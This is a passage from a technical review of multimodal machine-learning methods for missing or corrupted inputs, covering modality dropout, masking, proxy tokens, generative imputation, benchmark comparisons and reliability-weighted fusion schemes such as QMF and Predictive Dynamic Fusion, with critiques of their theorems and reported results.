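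3. Rotate the fused model's directions three quarters of the way towards the text-only ones, along the shortest path. A direction that is 16° off turns by 12°.
4. Rebuild the matrix with the new directions, leaving its strengths, output directions and weaker components unchanged.

A short proof shows that no other change of the same size brings the directions closer to the text-only model. The result is about angles, and Sui and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee better predictions.

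In the cross-attention models, the repair raised the score without images from 66.35 to 74.41 on SNLI-VE, from 57.63 to 60.88 on the memes and from 80.00 to 81.41 on the X-rays. Scores with both inputs fell by 0.11, 1.27 and 0.13. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and only 0.01 for BLIP-2 on SNLI-VE. On A-OKVQA, accuracy without images rose by 2.1 points, but accuracy with images fell from 50.8% to 47.4%, about the same as the text-only model, so the repair had removed nearly all the benefit of the images.

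The repair also requires a trained text-only model, which can take over whenever the image is unusable. That model scores 81.85 on SNLI-VE and 68.41 on the memes, well above the repaired model on both. Geodesic Unlearning is worth considering mainly when only one model can be deployed and it cannot be retrained.

Two of the control experiments make me-too explanations based on rotation alone hard to accept.

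If rotation caused the loss, correcting the layer with the largest angle should help most. On the X-rays, choosing the layer by angle alone gained 0.34 points, choosing by harm alone gained 0.72, and combining them gained 1.41. The other control rotated the same layer towards the same text-only directions, but by mixing the two sets of vectors in fixed proportions. When the angle is 16°, mixing turns a direction by 12.02° and Geodesic Unlearning turns it by 12.00°. Even at 90°, the two differ by only about 4°. On SNLI-VE, mixing scored 66.84, barely above the unrepaired model, while Geodesic Unlearning scored 74.41. Such a small difference in angle seems unlikely to explain a gap of 7.6 points. Either the model is extremely sensitive to a few directions, or the two procedures differ in some other way.

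### Absent and damaged inputs

A damaged input can do more harm than a missing one, because the model keeps using it. Suppose two sensors estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1 and 9. A model that averages them equally has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, while the better sensor alone has an error variance of 1. With equal weights, the worse sensor helps only if its variance is below 3.

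Xia and colleagues saw that partly corrupted radio-tag (RFID) signals could hurt performance more than completely missing ones. They used XRF55, a dataset in which radar, WiFi and RFID record people performing 55 actions, and at test time damaged one signal at a time by adding noise, deleting some of its features or removing stretches of time. They based this finding on plotted curves and did not report the size of the effect.

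The paper's accuracy table suggests why this happened with the radio tags. Radar and WiFi together gave 89.92% in one network, and adding the tags raised this only to 90.09%. In a second network, adding them lowered accuracy from 91.86% to 90.45%. When an input contributes this little, losing it barely hurts accuracy, and noise in it can do little except harm. The result shouldn't be assumed to hold for a modality that contributes most of the accuracy, such as text in sentiment data.

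Kong and colleagues tested gaps within inputs by hiding continuous stretches of text, sound and video, varying the missing share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. Their network had been trained on such gaps. The average error rose only from about 0.60 with 40% of the text hidden to 0.65 with 80% hidden, but reached 0.80 with no text left. Losing all the sound gave 0.61 and losing all the video gave 0.60, so hiding 40% of the text did about as much harm as removing the video.

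The gentle slope up to 80% probably understates the loss, because the text was hidden after encoding and the remaining vectors still carry traces of the hidden words, as the previous section explained. Those traces vanish only when all the text is gone, which may account for part of the sudden jump at the end. Testing only at 20% or 40% would miss that jump.

Averages also conceal changes in individual predictions. In one test on 728 clips, hiding 40% of one or more inputs made 22 of the final model's correct predictions wrong and 26 of its wrong ones right, so accuracy rose slightly. The position of a gap can matter more than its length. One clip that went wrong was about the difficulty of getting educational resources. The gap covered the words "really difficult for me" and parts of the sound and video, and the prediction changed from negative to positive.

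The loss from gaps also depends on the network. When Zheng and colleagues hid half of every channel, a network called ShaSpec lost only 0.007 in AUROC on heart recordings. Another network, Maestro, had its F1 on sleep recordings fall from 0.698 to 0.443, even though it had trained on recordings with the same kind of gaps.

### Vision-language models without the image

BLIP-2, a 2023 vision-language model that connects an image encoder to a language model, did worse without images, even though its language model can work from text alone. Sui and colleagues fitted it with a classifier and replaced the image with an empty input. Its score fell by 2.6 points on the memes, 3.7 on the X-rays and 11.1 on SNLI-VE. On SNLI-VE it ended 6.9 points below the same network trained on text alone, so most of that loss was avoidable. Training it both with and without images recovered 4.4 points there but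 lowered its score with both inputs by 0.5. The drops without images show that BLIP-2 was using the pictures, unlike the Nepali-English caption model described earlier.

These tests cover only classification. A classifier with no image can at worst pick the wrong label, but a model that writes free text can describe a picture that isn't there, which an F1 score on fixed labels doesn't measure. Sui and colleagues also did not test substantially larger models, so a developer who wants to use a current vision-language model should run the blank, absent and shuffled conditions on it, along with a text-only baseline.

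## Training a model to work without one of its inputs

A model trained only on complete examples has not been trained to predict from incomplete ones, which causes much of the drop in performance when an input fails. Remedies range from an attention mask, which adds no parameters, to a second network that generates the missing input. The more elaborate remedies have rarely outperformed a mask combined with training on incomplete examples, at least when researchers tuned both equally carefully.

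### Masking the absent input

The researchers behind *Fusion or Confusion?* built a deliberately simple masked model, SimBaMM, as a baseline:

1. A separate encoder turns each available modality into an embedding.
2. A linear layer for each modality converts its embedding to a common length, so that an X-ray and a set of blood tests become vectors of the same size.
3. A transformer processes these vectors as a sequence, with a mask that confines attention to the modalities that are present.
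4. A final layer turns the result into a prediction.

The same network accepts any combination of inputs and needs no placeholder for missing ones. They call this late fusion because each modality has its own encoder, although the model makes only one prediction.

A mask removes the absent input from the calculation, but the rest of the network still has to learn to work without it. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of record to predict whether hospital patients would die within 48 hours. Their fusion rule leaves out absent modalities entirely, as a mask does. When trained only on complete records, the model had an average AUROC of 0.786 over the 14 incomplete combinations on validation data. Training on incomplete combinations as well raised this to 0.812 without lowering the score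 with all four inputs (0.898 before, 0.902 after). On a second task, detecting an enlarged heart, the gain was smaller, from 0.712 to 0.720.

### Modality dropout

Modality dropout creates incomplete examples from complete ones during training:

1. For each training example, draw at random a set of modalities to keep. The set must contain at least one.
2. Mask the others, or replace them with a placeholder.
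3. Compute the prediction and its error against the example's usual label.
4. Update the weights, and make a fresh draw the next time the example comes up.

At test time nothing is random. Any input that is really absent gets the same treatment as in step 2.

Drawing the set of modalities to remove is safer than deciding on each modality separately. If two modalities are each removed independently with probability 0.5, a quarter of the examples have no input. For the heart task, Palo and colleagues kept all three modalities with probability 0.25, removed each single modality with probability 0.15 and removed each pair with probability 0.10, so each modality was absent from 35% of the draws. They also computed the error on the complete example every time and gave it half the weight.

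The random choice of which input to drop can also be weighted towards the one the designer expects to fail. Yu and colleagues drop only the video, by setting the visual window to zeros for randomly chosen examples. This prepares their emotion model for a lost camera but not for a lost microphone.

Dropout does not always help. Palo and colleagues used it as a baseline, and on their held-out test data its average AUROC with missing inputs was 0.775 for predicting death, compared with 0.754 for early fusion trained on complete records. On the heart task, dropout scored 0.667 and early fusion 0.671.

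### What dropout costs

Dropout can lower accuracy when every input is present. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five Mandarin speech recognisers on sound and lip video, replacing between 0 and 70% of the video frames with blank padding, a frame-by-frame form of modality dropout. They then tested each recogniser with anywhere from none to all of the frames missing. Recognisers trained with more dropout got more characters wrong when the video was complete or nearly so, and fewer wrong when most or all of it was missing.

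Dai and colleagues also compared the recognisers with one trained on sound alone. As the dropout rate rose, the recognisers' transcripts and internal vectors became more like those of the audio-only system. Dropout had made the recognisers robust to losing the video partly by making them use it less. They call this dropout-induced modality bias. A recogniser with this bias gets less help from the video when the sound is noisy, which is when the camera is meant to help.

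Since Dai and colleagues set the dropout rates themselves, the shift towards audio is an effect of dropout. The claim that this shift causes the extra errors on complete video is an inference, which their remedy partly tests. They first train a "teacher" model on complete video. A "student" model starts from the teacher's weights and trains with video dropout, and it is penalised if its internal vectors drift from those the teacher computes for the same clip with complete video. They report that the student stayed robust to missing video without the extra errors on complete video. Another option is to drop the dominant input instead. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropping text in sentiment analysis, or audio in speech recognition, slightly improved results on complete data.

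Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, later found a strong bias towards audio in other speech recognisers. They removed one input at a time from six models. On clean speech, removing the video barely changed the word error rate, while removing the audio multiplied it by between ten and a hundred for most models. The four models trained only on the joint task failed almost completely without audio. The other two, which were also trained to recognise speech from video alone, did better. This is a reason to include each input by itself among the training patterns, although the six models differ in other ways too.

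Cappellazzo and colleagues also measured how much the audio and video each contributed to a model's outputs. Even when the noise had ten times the power of the speech, the audio's share was 38 to 46%, much larger than they expected. But their measure includes effects in either direction, so noise that pushes a model towards the wrong word counts as much as sound that helps it.

*Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (2026) reports that almost all the models it tested did better with sound alone than with sound and video on a test set matched to the LRS3 benchmark. These two studies confirm that recognisers neglect or misuse video, but neither varied dropout. Sound is also easier to learn from than lip movements, which could cause the same bias without dropout.

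Dropout may also prepare a model only for the rates used in training. Maestro, one of the networks in MuteBench, raises its dropout rate gradually from 0 to 40%. On recordings from wearable sensors, its AUROC was 0.956 with every channel, 0.931 with 20% of channels missing and 0.864 with 50% missing. ShaSpec, which has no such schedule, fell only from 0.959 with every channel to 0.936 with 50% missing. But for the 50% test, Zheng and colleagues also removed 50% of the channels from the training data, so Maestro had trained on losses of that size. Something else in the network may explain its fall.

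### Learned placeholders and proxy tokens

A learned placeholder, like the one in Lepcha and colleagues' Alzheimer's model, adds only one vector per modality, but it is the same vector for every patient. A cross-modal proxy token varies with the inputs that the example does have. Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, designed it for models with two modalities:

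1. Each modality's encoder receives two extra tokens. The class token gathers a summary of its own modality, and the proxy token learns to predict the other modality's summary.
2. On training examples with both inputs, a penalty equal to the mean squared difference pulls each proxy token towards the class token it stands for.
3. When both inputs are present, the model adds the two class tokens. When one is missing, it adds the available modality's class token and proxy token.
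4. A linear classifier makes the prediction from the sum.

Suppose the text's class token is (1, 2) and the image's is (3, 0), so the complete sum is (4, 2). If the image is missing and the text's proxy token, (2.5, 0.5), replaces the image's class token, the sum becomes (3.5, 2.5), which is 0.71 away from the complete sum. If zeros replace it instead, the sum is (1, 2), which is 3 away.

Training the method takes little compute because the pretrained encoders stay fixed apart from small added adapters. On image-text data, only 0.27 million of 195.5 million parameters change. Reza and colleagues also use modality dropout in training. In their film-genre test with every poster missing, the model scored 11.55 F1 points higher with proxy tokens than with dropout alone.

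It is less clear that the tokens work by imitating the missing input. When Reza and colleagues removed the penalty in step 2, accuracy on Food-101 fell from 75.7% to 73.1% with photos alone and from 85.3% to 84.3% with text alone. On a set of 402 test videos of everyday events, accuracy with the picture alone fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, a difference of about seven videos. The ordinary classification error can also train the proxy tokens and may account for much of their benefit.

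The large margins over older methods should also be read with caution, because the models differ in size. On the CREMA-D emotion clips, the proxy-token model reached 76.2% accuracy from video alone, against 64.9% for the best earlier method, but it has 172 million parameters and most of the older networks have about 22 million. With both inputs, it scored 88.84%, and MMLoRA, which is the same size, scored 88.60%. The design is also untested beyond two modalities. A direct extension would need a token for every ordered pair of modalities, or 506 tokens for 23 modalities.

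### Separating shared and modality-specific features

A proxy token can only predict information that the two modalities share. Some methods therefore store shared and modality-specific information in separate vectors. A smile that is both visible and audible would go in the shared vector, and a hand gesture that only the camera records would go in the video-specific vector.

*Robult* (Nguyen, Kamboj and Do, 2025) trains such a network with three losses. An alignment loss pulls each modality's shared vector towards the vector computed from all inputs. Used alone, it would encourage the network to discard information found in only one modality. A reconstruction loss prevents this by requiring the shared and specific vectors together to reproduce the encoder's output. The third loss is the usual prediction error on labelled examples. When an input is missing, each remaining modality makes its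 own prediction from its shared and specific vectors, and late fusion combines the predictions.

The Robult experiments used labels for only 5% of the training data. On Hateful Memes, Robult's AUROC was 0.596 from images alone and 0.623 from text alone, compared with 0.524 and 0.584 for unimodal baselines. Without the reconstruction loss, it scored 0.582 and 0.590, so that loss helped. But the baselines learned only from the labelled 5%, while Robult also learned from the unlabelled 95%, so part of its lead probably comes from the extra data.

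Nguyen and colleagues report that Robult, given a single input, classifies the sentiment of CMU-MOSI clips with accuracies between 0.522 and 0.569. It was trained with labels for five per cent of the training set, about 64 clips. Giving every clip the more common polarity would score 0.578 on the usual test set, so these results are not evidence of useful robustness. Robult also needs every training example to have all its modalities, so it cannot be trained on datasets that are already incomplete.

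### Generating the missing input

The approach that needs the most computation trains a second network to produce the missing input, then gives the result to the classifier as if it were real. Diffusion models, a common choice, need a lot of computation because they start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the available data. On one hospital dataset in *Fusion or Confusion?*, the diffusion method IMDer took 203.5 seconds per training pass through the data, compared with 14.6 seconds for SimBaMM.

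MuteBench includes a direct test on PTB-XL, a set of twelve-lead heart recordings. Zheng and colleagues trained a diffusion model to fill gaps in a lead from the rest of that lead. They then trained three classifiers either on the filled recordings or on recordings with zeros in the gaps. These are the AUROC scores with half the data missing:

| Classifier | Gaps, zeros | Gaps, generated | Whole leads lost, zeros | Whole leads lost, generated |
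|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Flex-MoE | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.707 | 0.678 |
| ShaSpec | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.825 |

The generator helped only with gaps because it works on one lead at a time. When that lead is absent, it has no recorded signal to use and can only generate a plausible heartbeat. A generator that used the other eleven leads, which record the same heartbeat, might do better, but this experiment did not include one.

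### Nineteen methods against a masked baseline

*Fusion or Confusion?* is the broadest test of whether added complexity helps, covering 19 published methods on nine datasets. The datasets range from 2,199 sentiment clips to health records of 488,131 people with 23 modalities. The researchers rebuilt every method with the same encoders and weight initialization, tuned each one, and used five-fold cross-validation in which no person appeared in both training and test data.

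They compared 16 of the methods with SimBaMM by fitting a statistical model to the results from all the datasets. It estimates how likely each of three outcomes is to be the most probable one on a new dataset: the baseline wins by more than one point out of 100, the other method does, or the two finish within a point of each other. These rows include the strongest rivals and the weakest:

| Compared with SimBaMM | Baseline wins | Within one point | Other wins |
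|---|---|---|---|
| Best single modality | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Coupled Mamba | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| MulT | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| ARL | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| DGL | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

None of the 16 multimodal methods had more than a 30% probability of winning. Coupled Mamba's probability of winning is 0.64 if half a point counts as a win and 0.04 if a win requires two points. It probably beats the baseline by a little over half a point, but takes about 17 times as long to train.

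The strongest competitor to the baseline was a model using only the best single modality. On CMU-MOSI, text alone reached 40.8% accuracy on a seven-way sentiment scale, while no fused model exceeded 35.8%. Fusion helped on the largest dataset, where SimBaMM predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.756 for the best single modality.

The other three methods, IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec, are designed for missing data. The researchers compared them with SimBaMM at several missing rates on MIMIC Symile, where the task is to predict ten diagnoses from X-rays, heart traces and laboratory tests. They chose which inputs would be missing before training began, so SimBaMM also trained on incomplete records. None of the three methods reliably beat SimBaMM at any missing rate.

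MIMIC Symile is a poor dataset for comparing missing-data methods, though, because two of its three inputs add almost nothing, which leaves little to recover. With nothing missing, X-rays alone scored 0.645 and all three inputs together scored 0.643, while heart traces alone did no better than chance. Results with missing inputs on other datasets are mixed. IMDer scored higher than SimBaMM on a second hospital dataset (0.690 to 0.660) and on CREMA-D (0.684 to 0.638), but lower on the Chinese sentiment clips of CH-SIMS (0.454 to 0.512).

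The study also surveyed how researchers evaluated new multimodal methods in recent papers. None of the papers included hyperparameter tuning or significance tests in its evaluation. Cross-validation appeared in 11% of the papers, error bars in 21% and unimodal baselines in 82%, but the researchers did not tune those baselines as they tuned the new method.

Such habits can inflate scores considerably. The published code for DGL and ARL chose the final model by its score on the test set, and the same CREMA-D actors appeared in training and testing. When the researchers corrected both faults together, DGL's accuracy fell from 77.48% to 67.3% and ARL's from 76.61% to 65.9%. The share of the drop due to each fault is unknown. IMDer's public instructions create a similar problem by telling users to start missing-input experiments from weights trained on the complete dataset, so the model has already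 learned from the inputs that the experiment later removes.

The search for good settings began from those that suited SimBaMM, which could favour it. The researchers repeated the full search from scratch for one method, AUG, and its ranking did not change. The study doesn't include proxy tokens, Robult or vision-language models, so it doesn't show whether those would beat the baseline.

### Six network designs on physiological signals

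MuteBench compares types of network instead of individual remedies. CLIMB and MIRA process each channel separately, and ShaSpec separates features shared across modalities from those specific to one. Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro are mixtures of experts, in which a router chooses a few specialised subnetworks to process each input.

When whole channels were missing, the mixtures of experts lost the most AUROC on average in 16 of 18 comparisons (nine datasets at two missing rates). Both exceptions came from WESAD, a set of wrist recordings with only two channels, where the mixtures of experts lost the least. With half the channels missing, their average loss ranged from 0.014 to 0.113 across datasets.

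Size could have explained this, because FuseMoE has at least 68 million parameters and the other five networks at most 30 million. Zheng and colleagues therefore retrained one network of each type at roughly equal size on two datasets. The order was the same on PTB-XL with half the leads missing, where ShaSpec fell from 0.900 to 0.872, CLIMB from 0.858 to 0.819 and Flex-MoE from 0.763 to 0.711.

The score on incomplete data is a better guide to choosing a network than the size of the drop, because a network with a large drop can still score well. Maestro had the best AUROC on complete data in five of the nine datasets, and with half the channels of a heart-sound dataset missing it led with 0.755, against 0.677 for the runner-up. ShaSpec had the smallest average drop of the six networks, but on the MIMIC-IV intensive-care records it scored lowest both before and after the channels were removed.

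In all these tests, the training data had the same kind of missing inputs as the test data. A smaller experiment is closer to what happens when a sensor fails unexpectedly. Zheng and colleagues trained three networks on PTB-XL, fitted only a new final layer on complete recordings from another hospital dataset, and removed half the leads at test time. CLIMB's score fell from 0.832 to 0.799, ShaSpec's from 0.766 to 0.753, and Flex-MoE's from 0.729 to 0.658.

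MuteBench does not cover speech recognition or raw images. Only one of its datasets includes images and text, and it supplies them as precomputed embeddings. Its rankings may therefore not carry over to models that process video and audio of people.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Retraining is impossible | Switch to a unimodal model when an input fails. Geodesic Unlearning is an option if there is room for only one model. |
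| Any input may be absent, and the fusion layer is a transformer | A mask with modality dropout, using the combinations expected in practice. |
| Dropout lowers accuracy on complete inputs | Include the complete example at every step, or add a teacher trained on complete data. |
| The dominant input is the one likely to fail | Drop it often in training, and train the weaker encoder to do the task by itself. |
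| Two modalities, with large pretrained encoders | Proxy tokens, compared with dropout alone. |
| Few labels, but many complete unlabelled examples | Shared and specific features, as in Robult. |
| Short gaps in a continuous signal | Generation from the surrounding signal. |
| A whole channel is lost | A mask, unless a generator that uses the other channels does better on the same task. |

All of these methods assume that the missing input has been identified. If an input is present but damaged, the model needs an estimate of the input's reliability.

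## Weighting each input by its estimated reliability

Giving equal weight to two sensors with error variances of 1 and 9 is worse than using the good sensor alone, as the earlier example showed. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, proportional to 1/1 and 1/9, give an error variance of 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9, slightly lower than the good sensor's variance of 1. A damaged input is therefore worth keeping if its weight is small enough.

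In practice the variances are unknown, and they change from one example to the next. A camera that works well at noon may be useless at midnight. So the model has to estimate a weight for each input of each example, and most of the problems with dynamic weighting come from that estimate.

### Gates, attention and uncertainty scores

A gate is a small network that reads one modality's features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Kim and Riggan's emotion model averages a modality's features over time and passes the result through a two-layer network to get a number z. It then applies the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to get the gate value, and multiplies all of that modality's features by this value. A z of 2 gives a gate value of 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12.

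Each gate is independent of the others, so a model can open or close all of them at once. Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one raises the rest. Both gates and attention weights change with the input, so a disturbance affects them as well as the embeddings, which makes a Lipschitz bound harder to derive.

Gates and attention scores usually learn only from the prediction error, without labels for how damaged each input is. A low weight can therefore mean that an input is noisy, or that it is clean but not much use for the task. The hospital model of Palo and colleagues has this problem. It learns a reliability weight and a variance for each input, which jointly determine how much the input counts. A weight of 0.5 with a variance of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a variance of 2, so training on the task can't make the weight a calibrated measure of quality.

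Palo and colleagues then damaged the inputs in ways not used in training. The weight on laboratory results fell sharply, as it should, but the method failed when the heart traces were severely damaged. On the mortality task the weights changed little, and another network, Flex-MoE, scored higher on average under damage.

An uncertainty score is a formula that estimates a modality's reliability from its own classifier's output or the spread of its features. It needs no extra network, although some methods train one to improve the score. Engineers can also write rules by hand, such as giving an infrared camera more weight after dark, but these rules cover only the conditions the engineers thought of.

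### The energy score

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, introduced Quality-aware Multimodal Fusion, or QMF. It is a late-fusion method, in which each modality's classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A softmax would turn the logits into probabilities. QMF rates each modality by the energy of its logits f₁, f₂, …, f_K:

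energy = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

(The general formula has a temperature parameter, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1.) A lower energy counts as lower uncertainty. The weight is α × energy + β, where α is negative, so it rises as the energy falls. With α = −0.1 and β = 0, two sets of logits give the following:

| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Energy | Weight | Probability of the top class |
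|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 54.6 + 1 + 1 = 56.6 | −4.04 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 1.65 + 1 + 1 = 3.65 | −1.29 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The more confident classifier gets about three times the weight of the less confident one. That is sensible if more confident predictions are more often correct, but the formula uses only the logits. Suppose an image classifier outputs logits of (4, 0, 0) for a black picture, perhaps because most dark photos in its training data had the same label. The black picture then gets a weight of 0.40, while a readable caption with logits of (0.5, 0, 0) gets 0.13. Zhang and colleagues argue that a noisy input lies far from the clean training data and so receives a higher uncertainty, but this depends on how the classifier behaves and can fail for a blank input.

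The energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of (4, 4, 4) give every class the same probability, yet their energy is −5.10 and their weight is 0.51, the highest of the three. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by that number. The score therefore measures uncertainty only if the classifier's logits stay at a similar overall level from one input to the next.

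### The covariance theorem

What set QMF apart from earlier weighting schemes was a theorem about when dynamic weights should beat static ones. It bounds the expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, for a task with two classes and the logistic loss. (A loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less support.) With M modalities and N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

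expected loss ≤ sum over modalities of [mean weight × (training loss + complexity) + covariance(weight, loss)] + M√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The logistic loss is convex, so the loss of a weighted average of predictions is at most the weighted average of their losses.
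2. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which splits the average of weight × loss into two parts.
3. A standard result replaces each modality's expected loss with its training loss, its complexity and a term that shrinks as N grows.

Suppose half of the examples have good sound and bad video, and the other half have the reverse. A classifier's loss is 0.2 on a good input and 1.0 on a bad one. With a static weight of 0.5 on each modality, the weighted loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.60 for every example. If the good input instead gets a weight of 0.7 and the bad one 0.3, the weighted loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44. The mean weight of each modality is still 0.5, so the whole reduction of 0.16 comes from the covariance between weight and loss, which is −0.08 for each modality.

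With static weights the covariance is zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dynamic fusion provably outperforms static fusion if the mean weights are equal and each weight is negatively correlated with its modality's loss. However, their theorem compares only upper bounds on the expected loss. A smaller upper bound is a reason to expect a lower loss, but it doesn't guarantee one. In the example, the bounds are 0.60 for static fusion and 0.44 for dynamic fusion (leaving out the terms for complexity and sample size), so actual losses of 0.35 for static and 0.40 for dynamic would satisfy both.

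The condition on the mean weights also limits the theorem to comparing QMF with a static rule that has the same average weights. An engineer would instead tune the static weights on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The proof also has a gap, because Step 1 requires weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, and QMF's weighting rule does not enforce this. Suppose two classifiers each give the right answer a score of 5 and each has a weight of 0.1. The fused score is 1, with a logistic loss of 0.313, but the weighted sum of the separate losses is only 0.0013, so the inequality fails. Dividing the weights by their sum would repair it, but the negative covariance would then have to hold for the normalized weights.

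### Does the uncertainty score track the loss?

The theorem is useful to an engineer only if the weights fall as the loss rises. Zhang and colleagues assume that a good uncertainty score has this property, and they tested the assumption on the photos and texts of Food-101. They damaged half of the inputs, adding Gaussian noise to images and blanks to text, at a moderate and a strong level (5 and 10 on the scale that most of these papers share). With the plain energy score, the strength of the correlation between weight and loss was 0.27 on clean data, 0.43 under moderate noise and 0.51 under strong noise, where 1 is perfect.

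They considered the plain score inadequate, so QMF adds a penalty during training. It compares pairs of examples by their average loss over the course of training, on the grounds that networks learn easy examples earlier than hard ones. If example A has the larger weight, the penalty is

max(0, (loss of A − loss of B) + (weight of A − weight of B))

For weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and average losses of 1.2 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the losses are swapped, the penalty is zero. With this penalty, the correlations rose to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.74. Zhang and colleagues report only mild correlations on their two indoor-scene datasets and list this as a limitation.

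These results apply only to data from the training distribution, so the theorem does not cover inputs from a microphone that breaks after deployment. This limitation matters because sudden failure is the main reason for wanting dynamic weights. The theorem does apply if damaged inputs are as common in training as in use, but then a static model trained on the same damage is also a stronger baseline.

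QMF's gains are hard to credit to its weights alone. Zhang and colleagues tested the dynamic weights and the penalty separately and together on NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor scenes recorded as colour and depth images. Under strong noise, accuracy was 51.94% with neither, 55.14% with only the dynamic weights, 55.44% with only the penalty, and 55.81% with both. Training with the penalty but fusing without dynamic weights therefore gave 3.5 of the 3.9 points gained with both. Either the penalty also improves the separate classifiers, or the penalty and the weights have largely the same effect.

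QMF's lead over late fusion on this dataset disappeared when another team reran both methods. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported 51.99% for late fusion and 55.60% for QMF under strong noise. The rerun got 60.55% for late fusion and 60.18% for QMF, evidently because it trained the baseline better.

### Two successors with theorems

The rerun comes from Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Dynamic Fusion*, who proposed a different weight. Since the loss of a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the true class, they train a small predictor to estimate p for each modality. (The true class is unknown at test time.) Take a text classifier with probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and an image classifier with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and suppose the predictor estimates p at 0.8 and 0.4. The weights follow in four steps:

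1. The estimated losses are −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the text and −log 0.4 = 0.92 for the image.
2. Each modality's score is its own p plus the other modality's share of the total loss. That gives 0.8 + 0.80 = 1.60 for the text and 0.4 + 0.20 = 0.60 for the image.
3. A calibration step measures how far each classifier's probabilities lie from a uniform guess of one third per class. The image's distance is only 0.14 of the text's, so its score falls to 0.60 × 0.14 = 0.09. The text's score stays as it is.
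4. Softmax turns 1.60 and 0.09 into weights of 0.82 and 0.18.

Cao and colleagues justify step 2 with their own theorem. It contains a weight's covariance with its own modality's loss, which should be negative, and with the other modalities' losses, which should be positive. The second requirement adds no new guidance because they normalise the weights to sum to 1. With two modalities, each weight is 1 minus the other, so the covariances with the other modality's loss are the same numbers as those with a weight's own modality's loss, with the sign reversed. Adding all the covariances with the theorem's coefficients gives exactly QMF's covariance term. The same cancellation works for any number of modalities.

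Their bound is also looser, because the proof replaces each mean weight with 1. In the sound-and-video example, the static bound would be 1.20 instead of 0.60, and the dynamic bound 1.04 instead of 0.44. But normalising the weights does close the gap in QMF's proof.

The experiments are better than the theory. On the CREMA-D emotion clips, Cao and colleagues trained models on sound alone and video alone as well as on both. These are accuracies with Gaussian noise on half of the inputs:

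| Method | Clean | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 58.67 | 54.66 | 43.01 |
| Late fusion | 61.81 | 49.84 | 39.15 |
| QMF | 63.04 | 56.06 | 41.60 |
| Predictive Dynamic Fusion | 63.31 | 57.85 | 47.84 |

Under strong noise, late fusion and QMF both did worse than a model that ignores the video, while Predictive Dynamic Fusion beat that model by almost 5 points. Cao and colleagues also compared the methods on MVSA sentiment posts where the text and image classifiers disagreed. Late fusion got 60.58% of these right, QMF 73.45% and Predictive Dynamic Fusion 77.49%. These posts are a good test of weighting because the weights matter most when the modalities conflict.

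The advantage of weighting inputs by reliability nearly disappeared under more realistic corruption. When the noise in the CREMA-D clips varied over time, late fusion scored 60.80%, QMF 61.20% and Predictive Dynamic Fusion 61.40%.

Zou and Wei (2026), in *CoRiM*, object to basing the weights on a stand-in such as loss or confidence. Their method searches for the best weights for each example by minimising a "risk" with three parts: the entropy of the fused prediction (how spread out its probabilities are), the weighted average entropy of the separate predictions, and the disagreement between each separate prediction and the fused one. The search uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which at each step finds the modality that would reduce the risk fastest and shifts some weight towards it, so the weights stay non-negative and add up to 1.

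Two of the three terms in the risk function favour whichever modality is most confident. Suppose the text gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and is right, while a damaged image gives (0.02, 0.98). The image has the lower entropy, so giving it all the weight minimises both entropy terms. Only the disagreement term works against this weighting. The risk function can therefore fail in the same way as the energy score when a damaged input produces a confident answer.

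*CoRiM* proves that its search converges to a stationary point, where no small shift in the weights lowers the risk to first order, assuming that no class probability gets too close to zero. The proof does not show that this point has the lowest risk, and it does not cover accuracy or robustness.

The reported gains are modest and partly depend on how Zou and Wei tuned the method. On NYU Depth V2 under strong noise, CoRiM scored 63.04% (standard deviation 0.96), against 62.56% (standard deviation 1.84) for Predictive Dynamic Fusion. Zou and Wei also list results for ten settings of the three parts' strengths on that dataset. Under strong noise, these ranged from 59.48%, which is below late fusion's 60.55%, to 63.04%, which is the reported result.

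A copying error also affects the comparison on SUN RGB-D, a second set of indoor scenes. Zou and Wei list QMF at 45.58% under strong noise, citing the original QMF paper, where the figure is 48.58%. CoRiM scores 48.12%, so the correct figure puts QMF slightly ahead.

### Estimating the noise directly

*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes two criticisms of the earlier scores and proposes a method, UDML, with one component to address each.

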